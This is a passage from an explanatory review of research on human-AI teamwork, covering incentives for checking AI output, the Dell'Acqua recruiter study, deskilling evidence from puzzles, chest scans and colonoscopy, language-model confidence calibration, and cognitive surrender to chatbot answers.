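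In the invoice example, the catch rate was 80% at every error rate. If it fell to 50% when errors were as rare as one in 1,000, an error would have to cost $4,000, instead of $2,500, for checking to be worth the money.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is for the employer to plant errors in some of the AI's answers and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If the owner planted an error in 5% of invoices and paid $50 per correction, the bonuses would average $2 per invoice, which would make checking worthwhile for the clerk however accurate the AI was.

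If the clerk can tell planted errors from real ones, the scheme rewards the clerk only for finding the planted ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real mistakes, which look natural, but a very accurate AI makes few mistakes to reuse. Their theory also assumes that workers calculate what their effort is worth. Planted errors might help even workers who don't, by keeping errors common enough to notice.

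### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, tested whether people work less hard with a better AI. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

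Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, a "bad" AI that was right 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, learning after each whether they had been right. They then judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The main results come from those 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

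In the table, the figures for recruiters with an AI are the average for recruiters without one plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects. Scores range from 1, for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence, to 10, for a right decision made with extreme confidence.

| AI | AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
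| Bad | 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| Good | 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the bad AI made the right decision 1 percentage point more often than those with the good AI, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). They also scored 0.21 points higher on the ten-point scale, a borderline significant difference (p between 0.05 and 0.06, depending on the analysis). Because that score includes confidence, they may have scored higher only because they were surer of their right decisions or less sure of their wrong ones.

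The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the good AI (p < 0.01), though they didn't click on significantly more of its sections. Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so there is little sign that they were slacking. The bad AI seems instead to have slowed people down, perhaps because they were more careful, or because they disagreed with it more often and needed time to decide.

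Recruiters also kept working when checking the AI was no longer worth the effort. Dell'Acqua told one group of recruiters that their AI was right in more than 99% of cases. They still spent nearly 19 seconds on each application and overruled the AI about 15% of the time, always wrongly.

Recruiters working with the good AI overruled it on about 26 of every 100 applications. For their accuracy to end up almost 11 points below the AI's, about 18 of those decisions must have been wrong and 8 right. They accepted about 7 of the AI's 15 errors and introduced 18 new ones, so wrongly overruling the AI lowered accuracy far more than accepting its errors. These counts are rough. The same calculation implies that recruiters caught nearly all of the bad AI's errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time when working alone.

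Dell'Acqua also proves that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions, but the proof assumes that people who make an effort always decide correctly. Working alone, the recruiters were less accurate than either the good or the bad AI, so extra effort could improve their decisions much less than the proof assumes. Dell'Acqua expects a similar result to hold when effort makes people more accurate but not perfect.

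Two of the paper's other conclusions are also stronger than its figures support. Dell'Acqua attributes the bad AI's benefit to experienced recruiters, who gained 3.1 points over those with no AI, compared with 0.4 points for the less experienced, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish a difference between the two groups. The paper also says that recruiters learned to work better with the bad AI, but their lead over recruiters without AI was 3.3 points in the first half of the 32 applications and 3.1 in the second.

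Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues that accuracy was about the same with no AI, the bad AI and the good AI, and that an employer who wanted accurate decisions should remove the recruiters. The paper's figures support removing them when the AI is good, since the good AI alone would have been right almost 11 percentage points more often. Recruiters with the bad AI would have reached 75% accuracy by doing nothing, not 85% as Collins mistakenly says, and they did reach about 75%.

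Collins also objects that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several ways. Recruiters read that the good AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the bad one performed "well" and made "some". Nobody can tell which of these words mattered, or whether the percentages did. The AIs' recommendations differed too, but most recruiters probably relied on the description because they had only eight practice cases in which to test the recommendations. In eight cases, the good AI would make 1.2 errors on average and the bad AI 2.

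Collins says that the preregistration highlighted the confidence-based score and not the decisions themselves, but Dell'Acqua says that both were preregistered. The registration was under embargo when Collins wrote. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time. That seems right, since the p-values are 0.52 and 0.05 for accuracy and below 0.01 for time.

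Popular accounts have made the study sound more decisive than it is. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy* calls the results "clear and striking". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, as quoted by Collins, says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, but the paper estimates that they did 2.1 points better, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

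Other research gives some support to the idea that people work less hard with a more reliable AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), fact-checkers made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident.

### How people could lose the ability to correct the AI

Bainbridge also warned that operators who seldom do a job by hand lose the skill they need when the machine fails. This loss would lower the maximum accuracy of a human-AI team. When the AI was right on 96 of 100 cases, the imaginary person knew the right answer to 2 of the other 4. If lack of practice reduced that to 1, the person could add at most 1 percentage point to the AI's accuracy instead of 2.

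Losing skill also weakens the reason to check. If the shop owner caught only 40% of errors instead of 80%, an error would have to cost twice as much for checking to be worthwhile. If the owner then checked less, they would get even less practice.

People who use AI can lose a skill they already had, which is often called *deskilling*, or never fully acquire a skill they use AI to learn. To detect either, researchers need to test people without AI before and after a period of using it, and compare them with people who did the same work unaided. Otherwise tiredness, harder cases or ordinary practice could explain any change in their skill.

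### Learning with an AI's help

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with 132 people who solved logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave clues to the order of six objects. Participants worked alone for 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to a simulated AI, then alone for another 8. For a small deduction from their score, those with access could ask the AI for help, and it always revealed the correct positions of either one or three objects, depending on their group.

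Most people got better at the puzzles. In the final phase, people who had been offered one position per request placed fewer objects correctly per minute than those who had never had AI, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). Those offered three positions per request did about as well as the group without AI. A single position was sometimes already obvious from the clues, so asking for it interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

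People who used the AI on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 objects correctly on average, compared with 4.99 for similar people who had never used it. They also took longer, at 116 seconds per puzzle compared with 78. Light users did about as well as similar people who hadn't used the AI. Wu and colleagues matched the heavy users and non-users on their results in the first phase, but people who found the puzzles hard to learn may have asked for more help. If so, slow learning was at least partly a cause of heavy use rather than a result of it.

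The more informative AI may also have widened the gap between stronger and weaker participants. In the final phase, those who had started in the stronger half placed 5.19 objects correctly per minute and the weaker half placed 2.63, compared with 4.82 and 3.36 without AI. The weaker half had asked for help more often and spent less time thinking alone first. Some people may therefore have learned less even though there was no harm on average, but groups of about 20 are too small to establish this.

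AI can also improve people's unaided skill. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which medical students with no experience of reading scans judged whether growths on 30 chest scans were cancerous. An AI that was right on 83% of the scans could show the students where the growth was, describe its features and give the probability of cancer.

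In the second experiment, with 240 students, one group had the AI for the first 15 scans and then worked alone. That group was right on 88% of the last 15, compared with 78% for students who had never had the AI. A third group saw only the AI's outlines and probabilities during a 25-minute training session, and later scored 82% without the AI.

In the first experiment, with 336 students, those who had trained with the AI also used its advice better afterwards. They rejected 16% of its right answers, compared with 23% for students who first used it during the test. They rejected 65% of its wrong answers, about the same as the other group's 67%.

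The students could learn more from the help they got than the puzzle solvers could. Knowing where one object belongs is little help with the next puzzle, but a scan with a probability attached is a worked example of what cancer looks like. The students also still had to study the scan and decide. He and colleagues think this mental work allowed the students to learn, though their experiments can't confirm it. The comparison group practised without such guidance, so an instructor's comments might have helped just as much. The final test also came soon after the practice, and the results may not apply to someone who uses an AI every day for years.

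### Does existing skill decline?

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the chatbot misjudged in testing, so following its advice was nearly always right. Participants corrected 81% of their wrong first answers and kept 99% of their right ones, and accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points.

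On the new items at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. It fell only on fake items and did not rise on real ones. By the end of a session, they seem to have become worse at telling the two apart. If they had only become more inclined to call everything real, their accuracy on real items should have risen.

Participants' accuracy at the start of the session, before they used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it can't rule out that participants grew bored or that the later items were harder. Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the larger drop. The clearest conclusion is that people were not measurably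 better at judging news alone after a month of being corrected.

The way the chatbot helped may have affected how well participants did without it. They did better alone on fake items after conversations in which it asked guiding questions, even though their accuracy during those conversations was slightly lower than in others. But the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, so some of the links they found are probably due to chance.

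There is still little evidence from experienced professionals. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion*, looked for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. They found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without the AI.

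This 6-point fall could matter to patients, because finding more adenomas lowers the risk of later cancer. But the study compared two periods without randomisation, so differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a stand-in for the adenoma rate.

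| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced group while they had it. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance had changed significantly. The experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before the AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, so both results are compatible with a modest loss.

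The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they paid it little attention, they would have had little reason to get out of practice. The situations also differed, because the Norwegians worked without AI after it had been taken away, while the Poles did so during months when their centres were using it routinely. People who expect an alert may look less carefully when it isn't there, and may recover when they know they are on their own. That explanation would fit Rani and colleagues' finding that the largest drop came straight after people had used the chatbot, but no study has tested it directly.

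### When less checking is an acceptable price

If the AI rarely makes mistakes, it may not matter much whether people check its work or could do it themselves. In the invoice example, a clerk who checks the least accurate AI lets through 20 errors per 1,000 invoices, while the most accurate AI makes only 1 with nobody checking. Similarly, few people can still work out a square root by hand, but they rarely need to because they have calculators.

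For many tasks, checking the AI's work costs more than it saves. If an error costs $500, checking the most accurate AI saves an average of 40 cents per invoice but costs $2. A worker who stops checking isn't being lazy, and an employer who insists on checks loses an average of $1.60 per invoice.

But the reply assumes that people don't greatly underestimate the cost of the rare errors. Suppose most wrong invoices cost $500 but one in 100 costs $1 million. The average cost of an error is about $10,500, and a $2 check saves about $8.40. The owner would see a million-dollar error only once in 100,000 invoices, and might believe for years that checking was a waste of time.

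Higher accuracy can also come with more serious errors. When He and colleagues gave students the AI during the test but not during training, the students' accuracy rose from 68% to 75% because they gave far fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they caught fell by 9 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would count this as an improvement, even though a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary follow-up.

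The reply also assumes that the AI will always be available. Suppose people's unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 70% because they use an AI that is wrong on 0.1% of cases. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of cases, the lost skill adds one error per 1,000 cases overall, about as many as the AI makes. If it is unavailable for only one case in 10,000, the lost skill hardly matters, unless the AI tends to be unavailable in emergencies, when people need their skill most.

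Having people handle some cases without the AI keeps them in practice but leads to more errors. If people who are right 80% of the time handled 5% of cases alone, they would make about 10 errors in every 1,000 cases, while the AI would make about one if it handled all 1,000. If people instead answered those cases first and then saw the AI's answer before deciding, they would still get the practice and could correct most of their errors, but each case would take longer.

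## Confidence calibration in people, models and teams

People could check an AI's work faster if they knew which of its answers were likely to be wrong. The AI's confidence or their own can help them find those answers, but only if it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

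Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten of equal width, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. The Brier score needs no bins:

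Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If an answer's true probability of being right is q, its expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is lowest when p equals q, so overstating confidence makes the score worse. But the second term shrinks as q approaches 1, so a more accurate model tends to have a better Brier score even if its calibration is no better.

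A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three models each answer 100 four-option questions and get 80 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
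|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| B | 96% on 75 answers (72 right), 32% on the other 25 (8 right) | 0 | 0.083 | 0.88 |
| C | 99% on all 80 right answers, 90% on all 20 wrong ones | 0.17 | 0.162 | 1.00 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores are useless for finding errors. Someone with time to check 25 of its answers would have to pick them at random and would find about 5 of the 20 errors. Checking model B's 25 low-confidence answers would find 17. Model C is overconfident, but a user who had learned to check every answer below 95% confidence would find all 20. Model C's Brier score is almost the same as model A's, so the Brier score alone is a poor guide to how much checking a model could save.

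### Whose confidence?

A human-AI team involves three kinds of confidence: the AI's confidence in its answer, the person's confidence in their own answer, and the person's confidence in the AI. For example, an AI might be 70% sure of its diagnosis, while a doctor is 60% sure of their own and 90% sure that the AI is right.

A language model's confidence can be measured in two ways. Researchers with access to the probabilities it computes for each possible next word can work out how strongly it favours one answer. Anyone can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. The two measures don't always match. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that this information is almost unrelated to the internal signal behind their stated confidence.

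In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models expressed more confidence in an answer, and were less well calibrated, when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Someone who wants a more realistic confidence estimate could therefore paste the model's answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be right.

### Are more capable models better calibrated?

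More capable models are better calibrated on average, but much of the improvement may come from being right more often. The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, lists the accuracy of 55 models and a calibration error for nearly all of them. This error resembles the expected calibration error (ECE) but gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The least accurate model answers 2.7% of questions correctly and has a calibration error of 89 points, while the most accurate answers 54.8% correctly and has an error of 39 points.

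Higher accuracy alone could have produced this large apparent improvement in calibration, without any model becoming more cautious. A model that gave 93% confidence on every question would have an error of about 90 points at the lower accuracy and 38 at the higher one. The model in second place does seem more cautious. It is right on 46.5% of questions with an error of only 20 points, so its average confidence can't be above about 67%. The model in third place is equally accurate but has an error of 51 points.

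These questions also exaggerate overconfidence, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours questions with a tempting wrong answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used a broader mix of tests and found that 11 models released up to mid-2025 had an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. This *hard-easy effect* appears whenever confidence falls less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

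*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of different sizes. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests, and larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to that range. A model could also be well calibrated on one test and badly overconfident on the other. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence needed almost no correction on school science questions but a very large correction on questions about common misconceptions.

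There is better evidence that models designed to reason at length before answering are better calibrated. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They could work out the true probability from US life tables. The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the ordinary chat models. Accuracy can't explain a difference that large, because the reasoning models scored 54.2% on average and the chat models 52.8%.

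*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 unpublished four-option questions. The larger model in each generation had a better (lower) Brier score than the smaller one. More reasoning also helped, up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at its standard one and 0.121 at its high one. But Brier scores also depend on accuracy, so they don't show how much of either gain came from better calibration. Someone who guessed at random and always gave 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, worse than both of Google's older models in the comparison.

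ffrench-Constant and colleagues also say that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That claim is weak, because its Brier score and the winner's were both 0.103 after rounding.

Training can make models more accurate while damaging their discrimination. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has extra help, such as the correct solution. The copy answers with near certainty because it has the solution, and the model learns to express the same high confidence without it.

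With one version of this method, a small model's accuracy on chemistry questions rose from 31% to 49% and its average confidence from 90% to 97%. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 to 48 percentage points, which fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' description of the method as worsening overconfidence. They have stronger evidence that it makes confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On a test of using software tools, accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, but the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40% to 9%, because the model was almost completely confident in nearly every answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to state how often its own attempts at a question succeeded, that chance rose to 56% and accuracy to 71%.

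A more capable model can therefore become more like model A. If it is right on 95% of questions and expresses 95% confidence in every answer, its calibration is excellent, but a user who sees only fluent text has no sign of which 5% of answers are wrong.

### What people think the AI knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right from the text alone. Participants read a question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. They didn't see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from its word probabilities.

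| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal confidence was a much better guide. They call this difference the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*, meaning that people's confidence in the models matched the models' accuracy less well than the models' internal confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated how accurate the models were.

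Some of that overestimation probably comes from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. A participant who expected it to do as well as it usually does would have seemed to overestimate its accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because the AUC depends only on whether people rated right answers above wrong ones.

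Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People also trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure" than with "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps were smaller.

But participants' own answers to those questions were no more accurate than the model's. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. Learning that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the person knows a better answer, can look one up or can decline to answer.

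### When people stop saying "I don't know"

People who can't judge an AI's answer could still admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether they do in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could leave any of them unanswered. Some could consult an AI, and in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically.

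The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for not answering.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right answers, no AI | Right answers, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
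| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, with stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, participants with no money at stake got 27.5% right without the AI and 9.2% with it. So the AI led some people to give up answers they would have got right, as well as filling in answers they would otherwise have left blank.

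Experiment 2 also measured people's confidence in their own answers. Without the AI or any stakes, participants were 30% confident on average and right on 28% of questions, so they were well calibrated overall. With the AI, they were 76% confident and right on 10%. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this with earlier findings that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. People seem to mistake what they have just learned from an outside source for their own knowledge, and in this experiment what the AI told them was wrong.

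Paying for accuracy helped a little. In experiment 2, participants with money at stake consulted the AI on 4.9 of the 6 questions, compared with 5.4 for those without, and their accuracy with it was 17% rather than 10%. In experiments 3 and 4, participants with stakes also said "I don't know" more often when they had the AI than those without stakes. But they still answered far too often, since under these payments answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% sure. The rates in the table imply that participants in experiment 2 lost an average of about 1 cent per question without the AI and 6 cents with it. Larger stakes might have changed behaviour more.

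These experiments measure how vulnerable people are to an AI's errors, not the net effect of using AI, because the researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. If people had followed correct advice nearly every time, an AI that was right on only about a fifth of such questions would have made up for the harm.

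Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was so unreliable, but nobody told participants it was unreliable. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has good reason to answer with its help instead of saying "I don't know". The rise in confidence is reasonable for the same reason, though 76% confidence was a serious mistake here. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they do, a more accurate AI would leave people with fewer wrong answers, but more confidence in them than they would have had alone.

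### When the AI disagrees

AI advice can also make people less confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment that Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School published in August 2026. Each of 440 participants had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give them, and predicted how much the other player had given in return. The researchers then showed participants an estimate that supposedly came from an AI, but that they had actually set above or below each participant's prediction, and let them revise their prediction.

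Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and confidence fell more among those who rejected it. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall might have happened anyway, for example because participants had more time to doubt themselves.

The two studies are reasonably consistent. Most people had little idea of the answers to the film questions, so the AI gave them an answer to be confident in. In the money game, people had already committed to a prediction when the AI contradicted it.

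Losing confidence after a disagreement is often the right response. Suppose a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 80%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%.

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the person's chance of being right when the two disagree is only 11%. So someone who sticks to an answer against a more accurate AI should lose more confidence, unless they have information that the AI lacks. In the experiment, the AI's estimate contained no information, so the fall in confidence was unjustified, but participants couldn't have known that.

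People whose confidence tracks their accuracy can be more selective about when to change their answer after an AI disagrees with them. Among participants like this, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the AI's estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference to whether the other participants took the AI's advice.

### What a team can gain from confidence

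If both members state their confidence, an obvious rule is to follow the more confident one. The rule matters only when they disagree. In the 100-case example, the first AI was right in 73% of disagreements and the more accurate AI in 90%. To achieve synergy, the rule would have to be right in a higher percentage of disagreements than the AI on the team. So the better the AI, the more reliably the members' confidence must indicate which of them is right.

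Shared errors also leave fewer disagreements to learn from. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the standard formula

P(both wrong) = e_H e_M + ρ √(e_H (1 − e_H) e_M (1 − e_M)),

where e_H and e_M are the error rates of the human and the machine, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly one of them is right on 32% of cases. If the correlation is 0.8, that falls to 6.4%.

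Guo and colleagues argue that some rule using only the two answers and the two confidences can achieve synergy when this correlation is below a threshold, but that no such rule can above it. They assume yes-or-no questions, evidence that follows bell curves of equal width, and members who don't discuss the case. When they combined people's recorded answers to an image-sorting test with those of AI models, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points over their better member. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points, which could have been chance.

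The general point about shared errors is sound, but the threshold formula isn't safe to use in practice because it is an approximation for members who are barely better than chance. For two members who are right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1. Guo and colleagues also say that higher accuracy makes synergy harder, but their simplified formula sets the threshold for two equally accurate members at about that accuracy, so it would allow more correlation as accuracy rises.

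Good calibration in both the person and the AI doesn't guarantee that the team will be more accurate. Suppose the person and the AI each judge 100 yes-or-no cases, with either 90% or 60% confidence in each answer.

| AI's confidence | Person's confidence | Cases | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 90% | 60% | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 60% | 90% | 25 | 25 | 20 |
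| 60% | 60% | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a person and a model are both perfectly calibrated on the same 100 cases. Each is right on 45 of the 50 cases where they are 90% confident and on 30 of the 50 where they are 60% confident, for a total of 75. A team that follows the more confident member could still get only 70 right, fewer than either alone. Following the less confident member would then give 80, but that rule would do badly on most tasks. The team can't tell from calibration alone which rule suits its task.

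*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Peng and colleagues about teams that know only that their members' confidences are calibrated. No fixed rule for combining those confidences, except a trivial one such as always following the same member, can guarantee that the team will do at least as well as its worse member. The theorem still allows a rule to work well on a particular task where someone has tested it.

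As a remedy, Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez proposed calibrating the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI's 90% would become 100% when the person is confident and 80% when the person is unsure. This requires records of how confident people were on past cases, which few organisations keep.

Nalisnick and colleagues also study software that combines a person's answer with an AI's probabilities. They assume that the person and the AI are each calibrated within some grouping of the cases, and that the person gives only an answer, without a confidence level. They prove that the combination can keep all the information in the AI's confidence but generally loses some of what the person knows, because a bare "yes" is the same whether the person is 55% or 99% sure.

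They also examine a popular method that updates the AI's probabilities according to how often the person gives each answer when that answer is right and when it is wrong. Suppose an AI gives an 80% probability that a growth is cancerous, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time on both cancerous and harmless growths says it is cancerous. The method multiplies the AI's odds of 4 to 1 by 4 for the doctor's answer, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. That is correct if the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI has already made perfect use of the same scan and the doctor knows nothing else, the right figure is still 80%, and the method has counted the same evidence twice.

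Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by making an AI better or worse calibrated and combining its judgements with those of real or simulated people. When people had classified the same photographs as the AI, the best-calibrated version of the AI never produced the best team. In a second test, on skin growths, the AI saw the images while a simulated person knew only the patient's age, sex and the growth's location. The best-calibrated version produced the best team in that test. Better calibration was therefore most useful when the simulated person had information that the AI lacked.

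## What human reasoning skill contributes

A person who has no information the AI lacks can still improve its answers by reasoning well. But reasoning well with an AI can mean at least four different skills, and researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another.

| Skill | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
| Solving the task oneself | Accuracy on similar cases without AI |
| Knowing when one is right | How closely confidence in one's own answers follows their accuracy |
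| Understanding where this AI fails | How well the person predicts which cases the AI will get wrong |
| Checking a given answer | How much more often the person rejects the AI's wrong answers than its right ones |

A user may know that a chatbot often gets dates wrong without knowing any of the dates. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. Someone who can't find the right answer, 5 cents, can still see that a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. On other tasks, checking and solving take almost the same skill, because a radiologist who checks an AI's reading of a scan has to read the scan.

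Someone who rejects an AI's wrong answer may have already solved the problem, felt sure of their own answer, distrusted the AI on that subject, or noticed a flaw in its reasoning.

### Three experiments on "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. Their three experiments, with almost 1,400 people, used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. On each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

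In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those without it answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was right, about 25 percentage points more, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points less.

These averages cover all the problems, but people consulted the AI on just over half of them. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The figures imply that they got about 45% of the other problems right, like people without access to the AI, so the whole effect came from the problems on which they asked for help.

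Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

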